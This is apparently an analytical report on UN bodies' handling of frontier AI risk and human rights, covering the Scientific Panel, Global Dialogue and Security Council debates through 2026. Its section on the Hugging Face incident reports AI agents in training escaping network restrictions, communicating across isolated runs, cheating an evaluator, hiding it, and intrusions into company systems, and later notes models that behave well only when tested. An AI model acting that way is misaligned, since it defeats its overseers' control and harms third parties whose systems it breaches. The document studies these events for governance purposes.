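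A court can treat such a case as a wrong to one family, and an engineer can treat it as a small-scale failure to control how a system behaves, but both would want to know what the company had tested before the boy used the product. Similarly, when the Panel discussed agents, members noted that agents can cause harm without an identifiable human in the loop, and wanted rules on liability and incident reporting to take account of who was in control. Victims seeking a remedy and safety researchers trying to prevent the next incident both need that information.

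Elsewhere the Panel discusses the two subjects without connecting them. It does not point out that human rights due diligence, which it offers as a remedy, depends on better tests of AI agents. To list the people a new agent might harm, a company has to predict what the agent will do, and for that it needs tests. But in other chapters the Panel describes tests for agents as underdeveloped and vulnerable to manipulation by the systems under test. A company could therefore carry out its assessment conscientiously and still get it badly wrong.

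The report names rights including privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and health, but it never mentions the right to life, the obvious legal link between the human-rights and catastrophic-risk framings. It treats catastrophe as a failure of risk management, even though a catastrophe would violate rights on an enormous scale.

Lawyers could make the connection themselves, because a state's duty to protect life depends partly on whether it could foresee the threat. Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know," a remark that UN News' *‘The science is here’* also quotes. His point was political, but the UN had sent the assessment to every government, which would help anyone trying to show that a state had been warned.

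### The Hugging Face incident and the September brief

In July the Panel named several subjects for its first thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. Loss of control was not one of them, though members left room for other pressing issues. The first brief, published on 21 September, was about AI agents and loss of control.

Incidents between May and July 2026 explain the change. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to the UN's summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

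Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate consequences were limited, but they could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later traced the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

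In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said three conditions for loss of control had been present at once: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel treated the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control, and found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

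The brief's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver lesson is that companies' current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and that agents may then knowingly break safety rules and hide it. Better security would address the first problem but might not be enough for the second, because agents that understand a safeguard may be able to plan around it. The Panel did not estimate the likelihood or timing of a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. That position is close to the central idea of catastrophic-risk framing.

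Neither the press release nor the UN's summary of the brief mentions human rights. Both compare AI with other high-risk fields such as aviation and cybersecurity, and the press release suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Twelve days later, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission connected AI safety with human rights in *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), whose subtitle puts "Human Control" and "Human Rights" side by side.

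### Misalignment or corporate misconduct?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel was too lenient on OpenAI and presented a company's failure as a technical mystery. (Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body.) In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which gives governments a reason to act without settling a scientific dispute about extinction.

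Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) have a similar worry about the official investigations, which by November included inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, they warn that if investigators concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions, they may end up building the company's defence for it.

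The complaint about language is partly fair. Tucker and colleagues quote a passage from the brief in which agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group, which sounds like a description of people. But they also quote the Panel's statement that such behaviour follows from deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and access. They describe a system that pursues its assigned goal in ways that people would reject, which is roughly what many safety researchers mean by misalignment. The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about which part of it governments should concentrate on.

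The Panel discussed liability, but noted the familiar problems of proving negligence and of losses too large for one firm to pay. Hugging Face could sue over the damage to its systems, but that damage was limited. The Panel was mainly concerned with what a more capable agent might do, and the size of Hugging Face's claim would be a poor guide to that.

### What governments discussed in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, nine days before Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI's agents had started getting around their restrictions in May, so governments were discussing how to control AI agents without knowing that some had already escaped.

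More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the Global Dialogue, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three lawyers on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. Guterres set out four priorities, all of which were already among the General Assembly's seven topics: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

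The United Nations explained before the meeting that the organizers had proposed grouping those topics into themes for the sessions. One theme covered the implications of AI, and another combined capacity, access and open-source models. A third paired safe AI with interoperability, meaning how well different countries' rules work together. Interoperability helps companies that sell the same product in many countries, but it does much less to address a danger for which hardly any country has rules.

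The three lawyers looked in the participants' statements for a shared understanding of the problem and did not find one in human rights. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China at the preparatory sessions in May, so at least one of the group's members was willing to use rights language when it spoke for itself.

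Security did not provide a common basis either. Participants often called for some coordination or minimal governance, but EJIL: Talk! found that they said very little about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. They kept returning to universal access to AI and the capacity to govern it, a theme the lawyers thought could produce commitments.

The largest group of states used no rights language in its statement. This is modest evidence that such language was not crowding out frontier risk in Geneva, since a short statement leaves out many things a government cares about. Access to technology seems to have been the main competitor for attention, as development had been during the drafting of earlier UN texts.

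The Panel's scientists left it to governments to prescribe policy, but the Dialogue where governments met had no power to bind anyone. Its formal outcome is a co-chairs' summary of the discussion, which does not commit any government. States did not agree on the list of red lines that campaigners had hoped they would record there, or on a body to check models before release. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

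### Mandate, expertise and powers

| Test | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Can assess non-military risks before any harm occurs, but can't recommend policies | Can discuss the safety of non-military AI, human rights and oversight |
| Expertise | Strong, but dependent on published research and what companies disclose | Uneven, since most states can't assess frontier models themselves |
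| Powers | Can't demand information or stop a system | Can't bind states or companies |
| Continuity | Annual reports, with briefs in between | Two days a year |

The Panel has far more technical expertise than the UN's human rights bodies. It is also fairly independent because, according to the United Nations, its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not review or approve its findings. But it has no right to enter a laboratory. For the September brief, it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models.

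That dependence matters because companies may not disclose what their agents have done, or may not know. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not have examined the Medicare breach in its July report, for example, because OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about it until September. The Panel warned in July that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

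Most governments at the Dialogue would struggle to judge such an incident even if they had the evidence. The Panel found that many advanced economies, as well as most developing countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also cited a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The Dialogue can include those countries in the discussion, but two days of speeches won't provide them with engineers who can assess the models.

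OHCHR and the Panel could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The Panel can judge the evidence from a safety test, and OHCHR can tell a government what human rights law requires in response. Neither body would need a new mandate for OHCHR to quote the Panel's findings when it asks the United States or China how they supervise developers, though both governments could still decline to answer.

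The Panel has also shown that it can work quickly by UN standards. It published its brief two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Dialogue is much slower because it meets once a year. If another agent escaped a week after governments left New York in May 2027, the Panel might report on it that summer, but the next Dialogue would not be until 2028.

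## The Security Council and the Secretary-General

Unlike the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the Security Council can, at least in theory, require governments to act on frontier AI. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every member state has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council's 15 members can meet at a few hours' notice.

### Why AI could count as a "threat to the peace"

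The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, members first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. They can then impose measures such as sanctions under Article 41 or, if those would be inadequate, authorize force under Article 42. Such decisions need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

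The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and Council members have used the phrase broadly. In 2014 they decided that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, although it involved no army or aggressor. An engineered pandemic would fit the phrase at least as easily, and so would AI agents that attacked power grids in several countries.

This freedom removes some obstacles to the right-to-life argument. Someone who takes a government to the European Court of Human Rights over a dangerous activity has to show that the danger is serious and close. Security Council members don't have to identify a victim or show a particular probability of harm, and they rarely have to defend their findings in court. If enough of them thought that a small chance of disaster in 2030 threatened the peace today, they could say so and act on it.

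They did something similar in resolution 1540, which they adopted unanimously in April 2004. They feared that terrorists would get hold of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they acted before any terrorist had used a nuclear one. Under Chapter VII, they ordered every state to:

- give no support to non-state actors who try to obtain such weapons
- pass and enforce laws against those attempts
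- secure related materials and control their export

A committee of the Council follows up on what states have done, with a mandate that runs until November 2032.

Resolution 1540 already covers some misuse of AI. A state that knowingly let a terrorist group use a model to design a pathogen would violate it. The resolution also requires states to control "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could help someone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If the United States put a dangerous model on its export-control list, a lawyer could argue that the resolution required states to control it.

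Resolution 1540 doesn't cover an AI agent that escapes from its developer, because the agent isn't a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, which describes a terrorist cell much better than a registered company running a legal test. Loss of control would therefore need a new resolution. The Council could still use the same method, ordering states to license and inspect frontier developers instead of trying to do so itself.

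### The veto and the narrow membership

In 2004 several governments, including India's and Pakistan's, worried that resolution 1540 let 15 states make law for everyone else. The permanent members kept their nuclear weapons, so much of the resolution's effect was to restrain others. By contrast, a resolution on frontier AI would mainly bind the United States and China, and either could veto it.

The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, so members can discuss AI far more easily than they can act on it. The Council first debated climate change in 2007, for example, but in December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution on climate and security that 12 of the 15 members had supported.

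The Security Council's ten elected members serve for two years and can't stand again immediately, so an elected member that takes an interest in AI soon has to leave the Council. Slovenia organized a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, its last day on the Council. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four countries recognized AI's potential for peace and security and warned of significant risks from irresponsible use. A resolution needs nine votes, so the four could not have passed one on their own.

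### Four meetings, 2023 to 2026

| | United Kingdom, July 2023 | United States, December 2024 | South Korea, September 2025 | France, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security | AI, under the general item on maintaining peace and security | AI and international peace and security | AI and international security |
| Briefers | Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford | Guterres; Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Amodei; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |
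| Loss of control | Zeng warned of human extinction | Guterres said humanity's fate must not be left to an algorithm, mainly with war in mind | Bengio warned that AI could irreversibly escape anyone's control | The main subject |
| Human rights | The United States opposed using AI to censor or repress people | Guterres wanted military AI to comply with human rights law | Guterres asked for global norms based on human rights | Little in the briefers' proposals |
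| Outcome | No Council decision | No Council decision | No Council decision; four members' statement in December | No Council decision announced by early December |

Extinction came up at the first meeting, where Zeng also suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Britain's foreign secretary opened the meeting by saying AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life". At a Council meeting seventeen months later, one of the two outside experts was LeCun, a well-known sceptic about existential risk. The country that convenes a meeting has a large say in who speaks, so the attention given to loss of control depended partly on who was invited.

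The informal meetings that members held in between also varied in subject. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists one that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organized in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation, and another in April 2025 on safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI.

The 2025 debate came closest to joining the two framings. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio said scientists did not know how to design AI that would avoid harming people, always follow instructions and "comply with human rights and human dignity". He was describing one technical failure with several possible consequences, since a system that can't be made to follow instructions reliably can't be relied on to respect privacy. He thought some AI systems could surpass most people at most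 cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and he wanted governments to plan for a loss of control even if the probability was small.

Choi talked instead about who gets to build AI. She asked for smaller models that need less data and systems that work in more languages. President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea, who chaired the debate, compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people, then warned that a technological divide could become a "silicon curtain". Other speakers covered cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, disinformation and international law. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* concluded that the Council would need to narrow its focus to take the subject further.

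### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France made a narrower argument a year later. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This argument is legally sound because it stays close to resolution 1540, but it concerns misuse, and France had called the meeting largely because of systems that nobody was misusing.

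Bengio warned the Council about losing control of AI. According to Stanciuc, he said that OpenAI's agents had done things that summer that would have been crimes if a person had done them. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but replied that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race and would slow down if they could, saying that they can.

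Loss of control is the only one of the three threats he named that is specific to AI. Governments have faced catastrophic misuse before with nuclear technology, and concentration of power with monopolies, and they have laws for both. Concentration of power is also an awkward subject for the Security Council, where five governments have held a privileged position since 1945.

Altman said that companies should not build advanced systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and safely control them. This would put the burden of proof on developers, which is more than most lawyers think the right to life requires. He stated this as a principle and did not say who would judge the evidence. He also said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

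Amodei was more specific about what rival governments might sign. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, then building the means to verify them. Xinhua's account of the briefers' proposals suggests that the Council has the legal power to act on most of them:

| Proposal | Who made it | What the Council could do |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Add it to the duties in resolution 1540 |
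| A common definition of AI incidents and a way to report them | Bengio, with similar requests from Altman and Amodei | Order states to report, and leave the definition to technical experts |
| Common tests for frontier models | Altman and Amodei | Order states to require the tests, once somebody has designed them |
| Verification of countries' commitments | Amodei | Send inspectors, as it did to Iraq, if the United States and China agreed |
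| Licences for frontier developers | Bengio | Order states to issue them |
| Sharing full records of what AI agents did | Delangue | Little that national laws could not do better |

Xinhua does not report any of the four asking the Council to use its binding powers.

OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company, Hugging Face, but he was the least alarmed of the briefers. He criticized science-fiction imagery and fear-based stories about AI, and said the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI among companies, among countries, or between attackers and defenders. He proposed more open-source AI as the remedy. Reuters reported that he told the Council Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because American models had more restrictions. His account suggests that tighter safeguards do not always make people safer.

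The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had also been expected to brief the Council, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026). Neither is among the four briefers in Xinhua's account, so every company that spoke was American. Türk was not on the list either, although he had himself warned of existential risk 16 days earlier.

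### What the permanent members want

The American position has changed a great deal since the Council's second meeting. In December 2024 the British delegation thanked the United States for its international leadership on AI governance (UK government, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). By the following September, under President Donald Trump, the United States was rejecting global governance of AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

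Kratsios said the same at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026), and said that "bureaucracies and centralized control" threatened AI's benefits. Tan reported that on 23 September Kratsios told the Council that the rapid development of frontier AI was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

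CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* gives three reasons for this position. The Trump administration thinks international bodies favour burdensome rules, promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, and are increasingly open to the influence of the Chinese Communist Party. It would rather set the world's standards by getting other countries to adopt American technology. None of the three reasons is an argument that frontier AI is safe. Only the second touches on rights language, and it gives the administration a reason to distrust a UN process on AI that uses such language heavily. The other two objections would still apply to a purely technical process.

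Despite the refusal, American officials still attend the meetings, and the United States has made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It mainly objects to any body that could supervise American companies.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took almost the opposite position, asking for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and hoping for an early global framework with broad support. According to Tan, he also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks, including those that arise within the technology itself. That language could cover loss of control. But much of the speech was about access. Fu criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology, an obvious reference to American policy, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

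He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, a Chinese initiative that he described as the first intergovernmental organization for AI. It is not obvious why a government that wants the UN to take the lead needs a second organization on its own territory. Tan does not report any offer to let outsiders inspect Chinese laboratories. China's support for global governance would be easier to assess if someone proposed a rule that was inconvenient for Chinese developers.

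Russia agreed that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. It wanted any international dialogue to include only governments and to work by consensus. Britain's foreign secretary argued that countries would get AI's full benefits only with regulation. France's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. Judging by these statements, Britain and France might vote for binding rules, the United States and Russia probably would not, and China's vote would depend on the text.

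### The elected members and what followed

For some elected members, the main issue was fairness. Pakistan had warned that a slower pace of development should not become gatekeeping, and the Democratic Republic of Congo had objected to receiving standards it had not helped to write. These arguments, much like those the Group of 77 had made in Geneva, were about development rather than human rights. Both governments could accept strict rules for frontier developers if they helped write them.

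The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and the safeguards those risks require, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted these to lead to a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also said that companies that build AI must be held accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy already are.

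These requests overlap heavily with what Altman and Amodei proposed in September. But Guterres pointed governments to the Panel and the Global Dialogue as the means to carry them out, and neither can bind anyone. The first two of the three dangers he singled out for peace and security, AI on the battlefield and AI-driven falsehoods, are long-standing UN concerns.

Council members struggle over wording even when they broadly agree about a threat. On 11 September they were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, which all 15 members must agree to. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the talks had reportedly been tense, partly over language on new technology. A statement on what American and Chinese companies may build would be much harder to negotiate than one on terrorism, since hardly any government defends terrorists' use of AI.

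### What the Secretary-General can do

The Secretary-General has no vote in the Council and no power over companies, but can use Article 99 of the Charter to bring to the Council's attention any matter that may threaten international peace and security. Guterres did so in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Two days later, the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. Article 99 can therefore make members consider a subject, but France, Britain and others have already done that for AI.

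He can also act less formally by convening experts, as he did with the Advisory Body, proposing institutions and speaking in public. In June 2023 he said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that only member states could create one. The next month he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity, and named the civil aviation agency and the climate panel as other possible models. The nuclear agency carries out inspections, the aviation agency sets standards and the climate panel reviews research. States have since created only a body like the climate panel, after the Advisory Body advised against an agency for the time being.

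Guterres also set up a Scientific Advisory Board in 2023. It has written briefs on verification and on AI deception. Bengio recommended verification to the Council in 2025 because countries that don't trust each other need a way to check each other's promises. Deception could make verification harder, since an inspector may be able to confirm which chips a laboratory is using and still learn little about a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it.

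The Secretary-General's requests for new institutions became more modest even as his warnings about AI grew stronger. In July 2023 he attributed the warning of existential risk to AI's creators, but in September 2026 he called runaway AI an existential threat himself. *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (CNA, 2026) reports that he warned about AI again on 16 September, after Trump had played down the risk. Six days later, he used his final address to the General Assembly to urge governments to regulate AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). By then he was asking for a risk management framework instead of an agency. Because the danger he described had grown, the smaller request probably reflects what he thought states would accept.

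### Who comes next

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a candidate to replace him (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. The Charter has no provision for what happens if the Council never agrees (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026). The one precedent is from 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie and the General Assembly extended his time in office by three years.

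Seven people were in the running in late September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. Several have records that bear on AI:

- Michelle Bachelet, as High Commissioner for Human Rights in 2021, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights, until safeguards were in place.
- Rafael Grossi runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, so he knows what it takes to inspect facilities that a government would rather keep private.
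- Rebeca Grynspan, as head of the UN's trade and development body, has urged countries to build a global framework for AI together.

Bachelet's record is in human rights, Grossi's in preventing catastrophe and Grynspan's in development, but these records are weak evidence of what each would do about loss of control over AI. Yusuf, Snyder and Giannopoulou (2026), in *U.N. Secretary-General Candidates May Agree More than They Differ*, found that the candidates' platforms share the premise that the UN is indispensable but struggling to keep up. The selection procedure also discourages bold proposals on AI, because a candidate who promised to send inspectors into American laboratories would risk an American veto.

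### Would treating AI as a security matter sideline rights?

The political scientist Ole Wæver coined the word securitization, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in a 1998 book. Securitization occurs when leaders present an issue as an existential threat and the public accepts emergency measures it would normally reject. The worry with AI is that if governments accept that frontier systems threaten humanity's survival, almost any restriction could seem justified.

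The Council's record on terrorism supports this worry. About two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, members adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. They did not define terrorism, and some governments used the resulting laws against their opponents. Members did not state clearly until 2003 that counter-terrorism measures must comply with human rights law.

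The sanctions list was worse for the people on it. In 2001 a Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets. Kadi had no hearing and did not see the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his right to defend himself. The court could not rule on the Security Council's decision to list him.

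Something similar could happen with AI. To stop terrorists from using models to make weapons, governments could monitor what everyone asks chatbots. They could ban the publication of research, or keep incidents secret, as Australia did with much of its review of the Medicare breach. In a declared emergency, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights, including privacy and free expression, but not the right to life. The security agencies that would enforce such measures would hardly be neutral, because they are also among the main users of AI for surveillance.

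Defenders of a role for the Council can reply that rights-based texts have not produced a binding limit on frontier AI, and that people killed in a catastrophe lose all their rights. They can add that the Council has sometimes used its powers to enforce rights. In 2005 it referred the atrocities in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, although Sudan had not joined the court. The Stimson Center found that many countries spoke strongly about international law, human control and accountability at the 2025 debate on AI, so a security forum does not have to exclude such concerns.

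The more important argument for measures against loss of control is that they would affect different people from counter-terrorism laws. Those laws gave governments power over millions of individuals, any of whom might be a suspect, whereas licensing and inspection would give them power over a few large companies that can afford good lawyers. The companies would still be entitled to a fair procedure, but inspecting a data centre does not intrude on anyone's private life the way searching a person's messages does.

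The veto also makes the Council a less likely source of abuse than national governments are. The United States will not let the Council impose an emergency regime on American AI, and China is unlikely to accept one either. But either government could cite the threat from AI to justify secrecy or surveillance at home without a Council resolution. That alone gives rights groups reason to want a say in the Council's discussions, since a warning delivered there strengthens officials' case for such measures in their own countries.

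If members ever drafted a resolution, they could include from the start the safeguards they later added to their counter-terrorism measures: a duty to comply with human rights law, a way for those affected to challenge decisions, and an expiry date. With those safeguards, an order to license developers and report incidents would threaten few people's rights, but an order to track who uses powerful models would still threaten the rights of a great many.

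## Has rights language crowded out frontier risk?

When the Security Council met on frontier AI in September 2026, the outside experts who briefed it proposed little about human rights. Someone who blames rights language for the UN's slow start on frontier risk could see that as support, because loss of control got a full hearing once governments discussed it in a different setting. The charge is a claim about cause: frontier risk would have received more attention if the UN had relied less on rights. Nobody can rerun the past three years to check, but if the claim is true, there should be evidence of three kinds:

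- UN texts with a lot of rights language should say little about frontier risk, and should say more about it as rights language declines.
- Rights advocates should have resisted wording on frontier risk when diplomats proposed it.
- Frontier risk should have gained attention only in places where people said little about rights.

Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments tested the reverse claim, that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms, so they don't settle whether rights language has crowded out frontier risk.

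### Word counts

The table below counts exact words and phrases in five texts, including titles but not footnotes or page headers. Hyphenated forms such as "capacity-building" count, but "developing" and "capacities" do not. The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words, and the text lengths are approximate. Resolution 79/325 is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. For the Panel's report, the table uses the executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read.

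| Text | Words | "Human rights" | "Development" and "capacity" | "Catastrophic" and "existential" | "Loss of control" and "human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | 3,400 | 14 (4.1) | 56 (16.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | 1,810 | 5 (2.8) | 48 (26.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Global Digital Compact, AI objective, September 2024 | 850 | 2 (2.4) | 15 (17.6) | 0 | 0 |
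| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | 1,170 | 1 (0.9) | 11 (9.4) | 0 | 0 |
| Scientific Panel, executive summary, July 2026 | 1,450 | 2 (1.4) | 10 (6.9) | 1 (0.7) | 0 |

Rights language became much rarer between March 2024 and August 2025, but none of the four frontier-risk terms appeared in its place. If rights language had been crowding them out, at least one should have appeared. The comparison is a little unfair because resolution 79/325 mostly concerns how to appoint experts and schedule meetings, which leaves little room to describe dangers of any kind.

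"Development" and "capacity" together are four to 11 times as common as "human rights". Some of that gap arises because "development" can also mean building something, such as AI systems or technical standards, as it does in 16 of its 48 uses in UN General Assembly resolution 78/265. Without those 16, the resolution's combined rate for "development" and "capacity" falls to 11.8, still almost three times the rate for "human rights". The count for "human rights" is also inflated, since half of its 14 uses are in the names of documents or institutions, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

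The zeros in the last column should be read with care because a keyword search can miss relevant passages. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discussed "retaining control" over autonomous systems and the "controllability" of future ones, but a search for "loss of control" or "human control" finds neither passage. A search for "existential" can also count passages that are not about catastrophic risk. The American ambassador who presented resolution 78/265 used deepfakes to illustrate AI's "existential" challenges, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*.

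Even perfect counts could not show that rights language crowded out frontier risk. The only text in the table that uses the word "catastrophic" is also the only one written by scientists. They finished it almost a year after the latest of the other four, and they didn't need the agreement of 193 governments. Any of these differences could explain why it uses the word, regardless of how much rights language it contains.

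Two versions of the same passage make a better comparison, because the subject and the negotiating governments stay the same. The AI objective in the April 2024 draft of the United Nations' Global Digital Compact is about as long as the one in the final text.

| Uses in the Compact's AI objective | April 2024 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | 6 | 1 |
| "Human rights" | 3 | 2 |
| "Development" and "capacity" | 16 | 15 |

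In the draft, "safety" mostly referred to AI safety institutes, safety frameworks and the AI Safety Summits. Negotiators cut nearly all of these references. They also cut one of the three references to human rights, so rights language did not replace the safety language. They left the development language almost unchanged.

The Advisory Body's final report is further evidence against a simple trade-off. The Body put human rights at the centre of AI governance and also named uncontrollable AI as a reason to reconsider whether to create an international agency.

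### Whether rights advocates resisted frontier wording

The published accounts of the Compact's negotiations contain no request from a rights group or a sympathetic government to delete a passage on frontier risk, which would be the clearest evidence of crowding out. Global Partners Digital asked for stronger risk assessment based on human rights law, which would have changed how governments assessed frontier risk but not excluded it. Rights groups also thought they were losing the argument. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, critics complained that the Compact's objectives were not sufficiently grounded in human rights law.

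Some rights advocates, including Kaye, have been dismissive of catastrophic risk, but Kaye was commenting on a report that was already public. By July 2026, five civil society coalitions were using human rights law to justify prohibiting AI systems that significantly increase biological or nuclear threats.

This evidence is limited because diplomats negotiate much of their wording in private. Crowding out could also happen without anyone objecting, which would leave no trace in the negotiating record. An official who has spent 20 years on privacy and discrimination will naturally look for those problems in AI, and may never consider whether a model could escape its developer's control.

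Crowding out might show up in how UN bodies use their staff and money. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts 729 AI projects across the UN system in 2024, up 80% from 406 in 2023. They include humanitarian work, climate modelling, education and trials of AI governance. Most of these examples involve using AI rather than guarding against it, and none is specifically about human rights. A full breakdown of projects by subject would be a better test of crowding out than any word count.

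### What governments raised in their own speeches

A negotiated text contains only what every government will accept, but governments choose their own subjects in the General Debate, a series of speeches at the General Assembly each September. *What Drives the International Development Agenda?* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) therefore treats the speeches as valuable evidence of what states want.

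AI came up in 128 of the 194 General Assembly speeches in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, as reported in Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). More delegations talked about AI than about climate change or human rights, as Shang (2026) also reported in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*. A speaker can discuss both AI and human rights, so these counts don't show that AI displaced human rights.

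The increase had begun by 2023, when Digital Watch's *Weekly newsletter* found AI in 39 speeches at the first General Debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rahman's staff and Digital Watch may have counted differently, but that can't explain much of a rise from five to 39. Governments were already interested in technology in 2022, when 91 countries and the EU raised digital issues, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 77 in brief*.

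A speech about AI may not be about frontier risk. Global Issues reported that speakers in 2026 were concerned about control, accountability and equitable access. Rahman singled out the line "No machine possesses democratic legitimacy", which could reflect worry about either automated welfare decisions or loss of control.

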